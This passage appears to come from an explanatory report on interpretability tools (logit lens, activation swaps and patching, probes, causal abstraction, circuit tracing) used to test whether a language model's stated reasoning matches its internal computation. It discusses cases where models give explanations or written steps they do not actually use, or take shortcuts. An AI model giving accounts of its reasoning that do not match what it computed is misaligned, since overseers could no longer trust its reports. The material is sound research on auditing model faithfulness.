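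One swap can also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asked for. This is expected if later layers look up facts about whichever country they receive.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions. These changed answers too, though substantially less often on all three Claude models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the two lenses as mainly decoding tools with little use for interventions, but the difference is one of degree.

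### Checking that the swap didn't bring the answer with it

A swap could also succeed without the model looking anything up. The direction for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the one for "6". The edit would then insert the new answer directly.

Swapping the animal might work only because it also swaps the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, 8 for 6, and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. If the animal swap worked only by swapping the answer, both should take effect at the same depth. On successful trials with Sonnet 4.5, the animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

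Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler alternative in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might never identify France as a separate step. It could activate a general "Frenchness", represent in parallel that the question calls for a capital, and add the two to get Paris. Nanda thinks this is unlikely. If it were true, swapping "France" should work about as well as swapping "Paris", but in Claude's middle layers, swapping "France" worked much better.

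In a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, Nanda found that the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined. The timing check therefore supports the two-step account on average, but not necessarily for every question. Verifying the explanation for a particular question requires running the check on that question.

If the answer follows the swap, it depended on which animal was represented, and the later layers retrieved the right fact about the new animal. That would support a stated step such as "the animal is a spider". Other pathways may still have contributed to the original answer, and an edit can activate a pathway that the model wouldn't otherwise have used.

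### Readable but unused

A probe can recover a variable mainly from parts of an activation that have little influence on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with 90 two-step questions. For each bridge entity, they averaged activations from prompts that imply it in different ways, subtracted the average across all the entities, and used the resulting direction as a probe.

They then split each probe into two parts. The first was the closest match they could build from 25 lens directions, and it typically explained only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. The second was the remainder. Swapping entities along the first part produced the predicted answer in 61 percent of trials, about the same as swapping along the ordinary lens directions (60 percent). Swapping along the much larger remainder produced it in 28 percent.

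Even that 28 percent success rate might have depended on the lens directions, if later layers used the altered remainder to rebuild the new entity there. The researchers repeated the swap while clamping the entity's lens coordinates to their values from the unedited run, and success fell to 6 percent. Clamping also keeps the original entity in place, where it competes with the altered remainder, so 6 percent may understate the remainder's effect on its own. Still, most of what made these entities recognisable to a probe had little direct effect on the answer.

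The model may also use a readable variable in some tasks but not in others. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages in a language such as Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or detect whether the passage switched languages. The lens found the name of the language at similar rates in all four tasks.

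The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the token positions of the question. Claude now named the language as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and "hello" became "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language on essentially every trial, and had almost no effect on continuing the passage or noticing the interruption.

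Suppose Claude explained that it had continued in Spanish because it recognised the passage as Spanish. The lens reading would appear to confirm this, but the swap shows that the readable label wasn't controlling the continuation. The explanation could still be roughly right, because the edit did not touch the passage's own positions, so Claude could pick up the language by attending to the Spanish words there.

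### Used but unreadable

The opposite happens in the line-breaking task from the previous section, where the lens misses the character count that Claude relies on. Gurnee and colleagues also tested the count with swaps, replacing every value in the forties with the corresponding value in the sixties.

When Claude had to state the length of a line, the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S, as it should for any number in the sixties. The lens found numbers at more positions in the first-letter task, where Claude never wrote a number, than when Claude stated the length. When Claude continued the text, the same swap did not move the line break. The pattern held across eleven passages.

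Claude therefore seems to hold the length in two forms, only one of which the lens detects. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares this to human perception, where a visual illusion can affect what people report without affecting how they move. Explanations are harder to check because asking about a variable can make it readable. Finding the line length while Claude answers a question about it doesn't show that the same representation was there when Claude chose the line break.

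### Bridge entities that compete with the answer

A bridge entity can also influence the output without serving as a step towards the right answer. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) compared how Llama 2 7B ranked three candidate answers on 568 prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge entity is Maria and the answer is Leopold. The correct answer ranked highest in 52.3 percent of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4 percent. In the remaining 5.3 percent, the top candidate was the answer reached by skipping the first relation, which in the Mozart example is his own spouse, Constanze.

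To find out why, they estimated how much each layer and position contributed to the model's prediction. The position of "mother" influenced the prediction more when the model wrongly chose Maria than when it correctly chose Leopold. Activation patching showed a similar pattern. This seems odd at first because the model has to identify Mozart's mother to answer the question.

Yu and colleagues explain the failures by word order. The activation at "mother" can't draw on later tokens, so it is the same whether the prompt stops there or goes on to ask for her spouse. The upper layers at that position prepare the answer "Maria". In the failed cases, the end of the prompt retrieves this information only at around layer 28 of a model whose last layer is 31. By then the model has passed layers 7 to 20, which hold most of the knowledge about Maria that the next step needs. The few remaining layers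 can still raise the score for Leopold, but they raise Maria's more.

This partly agrees with Biran and colleagues' idea that models resolve the first step too late. It also shows why a patching experiment needs a specific predicted answer. Changing Maria to another woman could alter the output in the failed cases too, because the model might output the new woman's name. If the model were using the new woman as the bridge entity, it would output her husband's name.

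Yu and colleagues then tried to correct the timing. Their method, back attention, lets a lower layer read activations from higher layers at other positions and then reruns the computation. They trained this addition at the sixth layer of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 6.5–11.5 percent to 37.0–47.8 percent. On the Mozart prompt, the added component drew mainly on layers 27 to 30 at "mother", as the timing account predicts. Some of the improvement may have come from training on this kind of question, so the gain doesn't measure how many errors were due to timing.

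### Why a failed swap proves little

Gurnee and colleagues tested lens swaps on four categories of words: countries, months, animals and number words. They used four questions per category and twelve swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials. Country swaps gave the predicted answer in 42 of 48 trials, and number-word swaps gave it in none. Month and animal swaps together succeeded in 34 of 96 trials, and most of those successes were with months.

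In the failed trials, the model usually kept its original answer, but the predicted answer often appeared lower in its ranking of possible answers. Doubling the size of the edit raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, so some of the original edits had been too small. However, no single size is right for every model. Neuronpedia's developers, whose *Jacobian Lens* page offers these swaps on open models, found that edits easily became too strong in smaller models, so they had to edit fewer layers to get the result they wanted.

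The direction of the edit can also be wrong. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's lens direction had been only weakly active, and this was especially common with number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers somewhere the lens doesn't reach, or may represent them along directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words. In either case, a failed lens swap would be almost no evidence against a stated subtotal. Number swaps can work in some settings, such as with line lengths, and averaged activations did change the result of a sum. The averaging method is therefore the better choice for auditing arithmetic, even though it needs many more prompts.

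Names that take several tokens cause similar trouble. Swapping the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" didn't redirect an answer about the composer of *Swan Lake*. When the researchers used directions built for the full names, the model's answer for the composer's nationality changed from Russian to German. Nanda expects errors in lens directions to matter more for edits than for readings. An edit may remove only part of a concept, and a stronger edit also strengthens whatever the direction contains by mistake.

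A test can also fail because it edits the wrong layer. In the sum described earlier, 21 could change the answer only at around 71 percent of the model's depth, so a test at 60 or 80 percent would have missed it. Some layers can also matter for avoiding a word but not for producing it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, then removed the concept's lens direction from layers 38 to 54 percent of the way through the model. Claude could still name France when asked which country the sentence described. But when asked for a country that the sentence did not describe, it became about five times as likely to say France anyway.

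A swap can also fail because a redundant pathway, of the kind Barez and colleagues describe, still produces the original answer. So the 30 percent of swaps that failed on Opus 4.5 don't show that the model took shortcuts on 30 percent of the questions.

A model that writes out its reasoning can also read an intermediate result back from the text. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position while Claude solved school maths problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly, which they take as a sign that the text served as external memory. If so, changing the internal representation of 42 after the model has written "42" may not change the answer, even if the next step depends on that number.

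### Moving activations out of written reasoning

Some researchers therefore patch activations taken from the written steps. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 1,319 maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each model first solved a problem with a chain of thought, then received the same problem with an instruction to give only the final number. The researchers took one activation from the chain, inserted it at the same layer in the last position of the second prompt, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token in the chain at about half of the layers.

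| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when told to give only the answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate per patch, early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Success rate per patch, middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Success rate per patch, late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |

The figures above 99 percent are much less impressive than they look, because each problem allowed so many attempts. A 200-token chain in the 32-layer Llama model gives more than 3,000 possible patches. Across a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded, or about 650 per problem. When random vectors of the same length replaced the activations in those successful patches, 20.7 percent of the patches still led to the correct answer. The content of the activation matters, but almost any disturbance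 at that position can sometimes help.

The second prompt told Llama not to show its steps, but many patches caused it to write them anyway. After a patch, Llama was correct 62.5 percent of the time when it wrote out its full reasoning and 10.8 percent of the time when it gave only a final answer, which is hardly better than without a patch. Many of the successful activations may therefore have carried the start of a plan, or just a tendency to write out steps, which the model then used to solve the problem again.

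This would also explain how activations from a wrong chain can lead to the right answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues found at least one such activation in 205 of Llama's 211 wrong chains, although successful patches were much rarer there than in correct chains. One problem was to find how many grams of chips a person could eat with 200 calories left for the day. In its chain, Llama correctly worked out 0.8 of a serving but multiplied it by the weight of the whole bag and got 240 grams. After a patch from the word "each" in that chain, Llama wrote new steps and reached the correct answer of 48 grams. The activation need not have contained 48, because the model calculated it afterwards.

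Patches from the first quarter of a chain also worked better than patches from the last quarter, at 33.6 percent versus 22.0 percent in Llama. Verbs worked best among the labelled token types, with success rates of 41.8 percent in Llama and 47.4 percent in Qwen. The written results of calculations, such as the 13 in "16 − 3 = 13", had success rates of only 19.2 and 11.9 percent. The written 13 could still have mattered in the original chain, because a subtotal is of little use to a model without the steps around it. To test whether the model used it, a researcher would have to change the 13 to a 14 within the chain and see whether the final answer changed to match.

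## Testing the tools where the true steps are known

In the experiments so far, nobody knew for certain how the model had reached its answer. A failed swap could therefore mean either that the model took a shortcut or that the test was faulty. To tell these apart, researchers need cases where they already know the model's steps, or have at least ruled out the obvious alternatives.

### Teaching a model invented facts

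One way to stop a model from recalling an answer whole is to ask about invented people. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) four models on statements about fictional characters. One document might include the fact that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

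The researchers invented 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-step question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the task. The test questions came from the other 243 chains, for which the training data included only the separate facts. No training document linked the first name in a test chain to the city in that chain.

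All four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts. They did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues could also check the probability the model gave to the correct city. It was about the same as for a city taken at random from another test question, so the models showed no sign of favouring the right answer.

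If a model can write "Hay" and then "Showing", but can't get to "Showing" without writing, then the written name, or at least the extra passes through the layers that came with writing it, made the answer possible. This means the model didn't make up the steps to justify an answer it already had, which is usually hard to establish.

Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of getting Llama to answer without writing out the intermediate step. In one, they trained the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, because the first look-up has to finish before the second can start. This didn't help. Layer order was unlikely to be the whole problem, since facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time.

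They then trained Llama to represent the bridge entity in its activations. They applied the logit lens to the output of layer 10 at the last token of the words that identify the bridge entity, and penalised the model whenever the lens failed to return the right name. On the training questions, the penalty fell to zero, so the lens would have returned the correct spouse every time. On the test questions, both the lens readings and the model's answers stayed close to chance. Llama had apparently memorised which name to produce at layer 10 for each training question, without learning to find the spouse of someone new.

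A researcher who checked the lens only on training questions would have trusted it far too much. On the test questions the bridge entity never became readable, so the experiment doesn't show that a readable bridge entity is useless. Balesni and colleagues also point out that their penalty rewarded the model for identifying Hay, but not for using Hay to look up a city.

Llama could answer some questions without written steps if the two facts had appeared in the same document in training, or if both facts were in the prompt, even among facts about ten other chains. Training on both facts in one document allows a shortcut, though, because the model can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly.

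The most informative version combined an invented fact with a real one. Llama learned that Scala was the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and then had to answer questions about her favourite language, such as who created it. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and it answered about 20 percent of the two-step questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues consider this definitive evidence that a model can combine two facts without writing out its reasoning, because no text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator. Running only the version in which both facts were invented would have led to the opposite conclusion.

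### Memorising, reasoning and a third possibility

Researchers can also watch a model switch from one route to another. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, plus 273,600 two-step questions built from most of those facts.

The model soon answered nearly all of its training questions but still failed on new ones, so it must have been memorising. At this stage, the logit lens showed a substantial probability for the final answer even though the bridge entity had not clearly formed. Later in training, when the model had begun to answer new questions too, the bridge entity was readable by layer 5 and the answer's probability began to rise at layer 6.

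This is a good test of the lens because the researchers had independent evidence of when the model was memorising. An answer that becomes readable before the bridge entity is therefore a reasonable sign of a shortcut, at least in a small model with one token per entity. The sign is harder to interpret in large models. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) cites work in which the answer sometimes became readable before the bridge entity in large models too. This could mean that the model took a shortcut, or that the bridge entity was present before the lens could decode it.

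Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the layer-5 activation represented the bridge entity. They replaced it with an activation for the same entity from an unrelated single fact. If the model represents Hay the same way in every context, it should still give the same answer after the swap. Early in training it rarely did, but the success rate rose together with accuracy on new questions. To check that the position mattered, they also replaced the activation with random noise, and performance dropped.

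The model failed on questions whose second fact had appeared in training on its own but never as part of a two-step question. Its lower layers still formed the bridge entity correctly, but accuracy stayed near zero even after 3.5 million training steps. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the upper layers. When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers look it up, and its upper layers only have to turn the result into an output. A two-step question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact themselves, which they had never learned to do for these facts.

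These failures are the clearest available example of a variable that can be decoded from a model but that the model does not use. The explanation also led the researchers to a fix. They made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that both could do the same look-ups, and accuracy on these questions rose to at least 84 percent in their main comparison.

Lin and colleagues found a much simpler repair. When they trained models only on single facts, the models failed on every kind of two-step question. They then added an exercise they call an identity bridge, in which the model receives a bridge entity and has to output the same entity. In the simplest version of the task, accuracy on two-step questions that the models had never seen rose to nearly 100 percent.

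It looks as if the exercise supplied a missing link. Balesni and colleagues had suspected that a model stores "Hay" in one form when the name is an output and in another when it is an input, so that the result of the first step is no use for the second. But Lin and colleagues got the same improvement in a one-layer model that can't take two steps at all. It gives every input token a row of scores, one for each possible output, and simply adds the rows:

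$$\text{scores}(a, r_1, r_2) = W_a + W_{r_1} + W_{r_2}$$

In the earlier example, $a$ would be Russ, $r_1$ "spouse" and $r_2$ "birthplace". After the identity exercise, Hay's row favours both "Hay" and "Showing". Russ's row must also favour "Hay", because Hay is Russ's spouse. Training tends to find weights that share as much structure as possible, so Russ's row takes on the rest of Hay's pattern, including the preference for "Showing". The row for "birthplace" then raises the scores of all cities, and "Showing" gets the highest score without the model looking up where Hay was born.

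The deeper models that Lin and colleagues tested probably do something similar. GPT-2 had the same pattern of scores, and its accuracy fell along with the one-layer model's as the number of possible first relations grew from one to nine. Three newer designs also became less accurate. But this evidence is circumstantial, and with stronger regularisation (pressure during training to keep the weights small), the activations for "Russ's spouse" moved closer to those for "Hay", as two-step reasoning would require.

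The finding weakens the inference that Balesni and colleagues drew from Nadia and Scala. A model can answer an unseen question correctly without having memorised the answer or working through the steps. Lin and colleagues looked for this in larger pretrained models by fine-tuning them on single facts and then leaving out part of the question. After fine-tuning, the models favoured the author's birthplace when given only a novel's title and the words "was born in the city of". The effect was strong for questions whose full version the models had learned to answer, and slight for those they still got wrong. So a question that passes a check for shortcuts before fine-tuning may fail it afterwards.

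### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, use vectors in place of written reasoning. Such a model takes its final-layer vector at one position, rather than a chosen token, as the input at the next. It does this for a fixed number of positions and then writes only the answer as text. These models learn from written solutions, so researchers know which steps the vectors should contain.

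Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined two designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on two small language models and using six hidden vectors. They first checked whether the models needed the vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden vectors as with all six. So even if Coconut's vectors encoded a search along several paths at once, as its developers had inferred from probabilities decoded from the vectors, the answers to these puzzles rarely depended on it.

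Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, show how this can develop during training. They took 405 puzzles from one of the same sets and changed a single link in each to make the other candidate answer correct. A model that follows the links should change its answer. Over ten rounds of training, Coconut's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent, but the share of its correct answers that changed as they should fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent, so its rising accuracy didn't mean it was following the links more often. Edits that didn't change the correct answer had little effect, so the model wasn't just confused by altered puzzles.

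School maths problems are a better test of decoding, because the models needed at least some of their hidden vectors to solve them. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens's last step to each hidden vector of a Coconut model, and found 30, 40 and 70 ranked first at three successive points.

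To do this for a whole test set, they wrote a search program that starts at the answer and works backwards, looking for each step's numbers among the top ten tokens at earlier positions. For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the reference solution in 54 percent of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65 percent, and letting the program take numbers from the question raised it to 93 percent. The other three models reached 65 to 71 percent under the loosest rule but only 8 to 17 percent without the question's numbers. These models seem to store a result such as 30, but not the 10 and the 3 that produced it. None of the models stored signs such as "×" in a form that the method could reliably read.

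A program that can choose from ten tokens at every position might find almost any solution it looks for. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe had the program search for solutions to other problems of the same length. It found one only 2 to 8 percent of the time, even when they counted the best of five attempts. The program also found a correct solution in 24 to 36 percent of the problems that the models answered wrongly, so the vectors can contain every correct step without those steps determining the answer.

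### Which steps were missing

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task with exactly one correct sequence of intermediate values. They trained a three-layer CODI model to multiply a running number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50:

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

On problems with two or three steps, the logit lens could decode every intermediate value. On problems with four to 31 steps, it could decode only the last one or two. Trained probes didn't find the earlier values either.

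The model may have skipped some intermediate steps because it didn't need them. If the running number is 7 and the next input is 10, the product is 70, which leaves a remainder of 20. If the running number is 12, the product is 120, which also leaves 20. The earlier difference no longer matters after that step, so the final answer usually depends mostly on the last few inputs. A prime divisor such as 41 prevents this, because no input can turn two different running numbers into the same one. When Liang and Pan switched to prime divisors, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

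If the model trained on remainders of 50 explained a 31-step answer by listing all 30 intermediate values, the early lines would probably be unfaithful even if every line were correct. Failing to find a step is informative here because two tools agree, the same tools find the step in shorter problems, and there is a good reason why the model wouldn't need it.

Even on the short problems, tests of where a value could be decoded and where the model used it gave different results. In two-step problems, the intermediate value could be decoded from all six hidden vectors. Liang and Pan then changed an early input, which made the answer wrong, and patched in activations from the original run. A patch at the marker before the hidden vectors could restore the answer completely. Patches restored about 80 percent of answers at the first vector, about 70 percent at the second in the earlier layers,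 and none at the later vectors.

Liang and Pan found a different boundary with another intervention. When they let the answer position attend to only one source, any one of the first four vectors was enough to recover most of the accuracy. A patch at the third vector may fail because the first two still carry the spoiled value, which would make patching too strict a test here.

### Checking a decoded step by changing one number

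When a model has gone wrong in an unknown way, looking for a known solution doesn't help. Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a method for these cases that proposes steps and then tests them. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each hidden vector and lists the ways to get that number from the question or from earlier results.

In Carmen's problem, the 40 could come from 5 × 8 or from 30 + 10. To tell which, the method changes one number in the question and runs the model again. For example, changing the number of sudokus Carmen solves from 8 to 9 should change the decoded 40 to 45 if the model multiplied 5 by 8, but leave it at 40 if the model added 30 and 10. Each proposed step gets three such tests, and the verified steps must form a complete route to the answer.

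For Coconut on GPT-2, this method produced a complete route for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three tests. The figure fell to 84 percent when each step had to pass at least two, and to 67 percent when it had to pass all three. Wrong answers yielded a verified route much less often, by up to 62 percentage points. The method did considerably worse on the larger Coconut model.

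The tests rule out many coincidences. If the decoded 40 becomes 45 when the number of sudokus changes, it depends on that number in the way 5 × 8 predicts. But the tests change the question and not the hidden vector, so the answer might still reach the model's output by a path that doesn't pass through the decoded number. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore don't claim that the model uses the steps they recover. They also warn that Coconut and CODI may be unusually easy to interpret because they learned from written solutions.

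### How a probe can succeed on its own

Besides missing intermediate results, the tools can appear to find ones that aren't there. The simplest example is a trained probe, which may learn to do the task itself instead of reading the result from the model.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label fixed wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so the model can't have computed them. If the probe predicts them anyway, it has memorised which label goes with which word. The measure of interest is the gap between the two results:

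$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a probe recovers the correct subtotal in 95 percent of sums. If it also recovers random labels 90 percent of the time, we learn little about the model from its success. Memorising can't explain the result if the probe recovers only 10 percent of the random labels.

Random labels don't catch every problem. A linear probe can add a stored 17 to a stored 25 and output 42 by itself. It can't produce random labels by adding, so it would easily pass the control. A better control for sums would be a number that the probe could calculate just as easily but that the model has little reason to compute. For 17 + 25 + 48, that could be 17 + 48 = 65. If the probe recovers 65 as well as it recovers 42, the probe is probably doing the addition itself.

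### How a patch can create the effect it measures

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing an activation can mislead researchers when they patch only one direction within it, especially if they found that direction by searching for one that changes the output. This can happen even though the model's own later layers determine the result, which makes changing an activation seem safer than reading it.

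Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations from two prompts, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. The patch measures how much of $v$ each activation contains, $p_A$ and $p_B$, and gives $h_B$ the same amount as $h_A$:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 3 when the performer is John Lennon and −3 when it is Johnny Cash, but later layers ignore it. The second would push the answer towards Yoko Ono if it were positive, but it is 0 in both prompts. The model normally uses neither number to tell the two prompts apart.

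We can also patch along the diagonal direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Lennon's activation is (3, 0) and Cash's is (−3, 0), so $p_A - p_B = 6/\sqrt{2}$, and the patch adds (3, 3). Cash's activation becomes (0, 3). Later layers still ignore the first number, but the second is now 3, which changes the answer to Yoko Ono. This happens because the diagonal combines a number that tracks the performer but doesn't affect the answer with a number that can affect the answer but is normally 0. The experiment may therefore wrongly suggest that the model stores the performer along this direction.

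Makelov and colleagues found this in practice. In a task where a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, their search found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They found a similar effect in factual recall. In the name task, they also found a direction that did encode the order and confirmed its role with further experiments, so the method can work. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

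*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their argument. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the same facts allow another description, which Makelov and colleagues also discuss. The layer might contain two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel, and the patch disturbs the balance by changing only one. They think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Under either description, the layer has no net effect on an ordinary run.

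A simple check is to patch the whole component as well. If a patch along one direction changes the answer but a patch of the whole component doesn't, the model probably doesn't normally use that direction to reach its answer. In the example, replacing Cash's whole activation with Lennon's gives (3, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged. The lens swaps that Gurnee and colleagues ran on Claude should be less prone to this problem, since they edit the residual stream and nobody chose their directions by searching for the predicted answer.

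### How a flexible mapping can fit any route

Some researchers use a method called causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. They propose the algorithm's steps, look for a mapping between its variables and the network's activations, and then swap corresponding values in both. If the network's output consistently changes in the same way as the algorithm's, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

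Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, some mapping will match any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, so finding one is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

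For example, if the model's activation for 17 + 25 + 48 differs from its activation for every other sum, a sufficiently flexible mapping can label it "subtotal 42" (17 + 25), and another can label it "subtotal 73" (25 + 48). Each mapping can also translate a changed subtotal back into an activation that produces the predicted total. Both routes would then pass the swapping test perfectly, even if the model used neither.

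On the task of choosing between two names, Sutter and colleagues found mappings that predicted the effect of every swap in untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. The mappings could be simpler in models that had trained for longer, so a mapping's complexity gives some information.

The proof doesn't extend to linear mappings, which favours the simple probes and lenses described earlier. But some evidence suggests that models store certain concepts in non-linear form, and a linear tool would miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the mapping should be. A practical precaution is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network. If it works there too, the match comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network learned.

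### When the verdict depends on the test

These precautions all assume that the model has one way of reaching the answer, and that a careful enough test will reveal it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The paper studies how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, a typical chain of thought is 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

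The researchers changed a number in one step, for example by turning the second 511 into 611, and recorded whether the next result followed the edit (641) or kept its original value (541). Over 256 sums and five kinds of step, the next result followed the edit 39.3 percent of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from the line above, it copied the edited number about half the time and gave the original sum otherwise.

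For the step that adds the tens, the result followed the edit in only 21.1 percent of cases, which seems to be good evidence that the model mostly disregards the written 511. Kang and colleagues then made the same edit inside the model, one layer at a time. The result usually followed the edit between about layer 5 and layer 19, but usually didn't at earlier or later layers.

Late edits presumably fail because the model has already computed a result. Kang and colleagues suggest that early edits fail because the remaining layers have time to detect a number that doesn't fit, and the model then draws on other parts of the text. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each of the others) while it worked through 20 different sums without edits. When they forced the model to use those patterns on the edited chains, the result followed the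 edit in 73.3 percent of cases. The figure was 14.7 percent with patterns from edited versions of the same 20 sums, so holding attention fixed doesn't raise the rate by itself.

The same written step therefore counts as mostly used when the model's attention is held fixed and mostly unused when it can shift. The higher figure, from fixed attention, is probably closer to ordinary behaviour, because an ordinary chain contains no planted error to work around. But fixing attention is also artificial, and in an unedited chain the written 511 and the original question both lead to 541, so there may be no fact about which one the model relied on.

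Looking only at the final answer makes the problem worse, because it groups cases where the model corrected an error with cases where it ignored its own working. Only the latter clearly suggest that the stated reasoning doesn't match the computation. Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an edit and sorted 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 44, carried it through to a wrong answer in 2, and reached the correct answer in the other 14 either by adding an unnecessary detour or by ignoring its own working.

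The choice of replacement can matter just as much. Jin and colleagues overwrote all the hidden vectors in a fully trained CODI model on the logic puzzles. Average vectors changed 0.39 percent of the answers and random noise changed 1.4 percent, which suggests that the hidden vectors hardly matter. Vectors of zeros changed 36.9 percent, so a test that used only zeros would have suggested that the hidden vectors matter much more. Zeros may have this effect because they are so unlike anything the model normally receives that they disrupt it.

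### Before a reading counts against a model's account

Suppose a model writes that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, and a researcher finds no trace of Lennon in the activations before his name appears. Before she calls the account unfaithful, she should be able to say the following:

1. The tool finds bridge entities in this model, at these layers, on questions where the model has to work them out. Without a known success rate, a miss can't be interpreted.
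2. The tool doesn't find bridge entities that shouldn't be there, such as those from unrelated questions, and a trained probe or mapping fails on random labels and on an untrained copy of the model.
3. There is positive evidence of another route. For example, the model may still favour Yoko Ono when the question leaves out the word "performer", or the answer may be readable well before any performer is.
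4. Changing a variable on that other route changes the answer to the one it predicts, and patching the whole component agrees with patching a single direction.
5. The result holds at neighbouring layers and with different replacement values, and preferably with a second tool that makes different assumptions.

That would be a strong case if the explanation came after the answer. A chain of thought needs one more test, because writing the name may have made the answer possible, as it did with Hay. The researcher would have to change the written name to Johnny Cash and see whether the answer becomes June Carter. If it stays Yoko Ono, she would still need to repeat the test with the attention patterns from an unedited chain, in case the model had worked around the edit.

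## Case studies that traced a computation from prompt to answer

Most of the tests described so far start from a guess about which intermediate result to look for. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, can find routes from prompt to answer that nobody guessed in advance. Its developers used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, and found that the model's account of its reasoning matched the traced route in some cases but not in others.

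### How circuit tracing works

Single neurons, the units inside a feed-forward block, are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the feed-forward blocks. It consists of "features", artificial units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.

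Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones:

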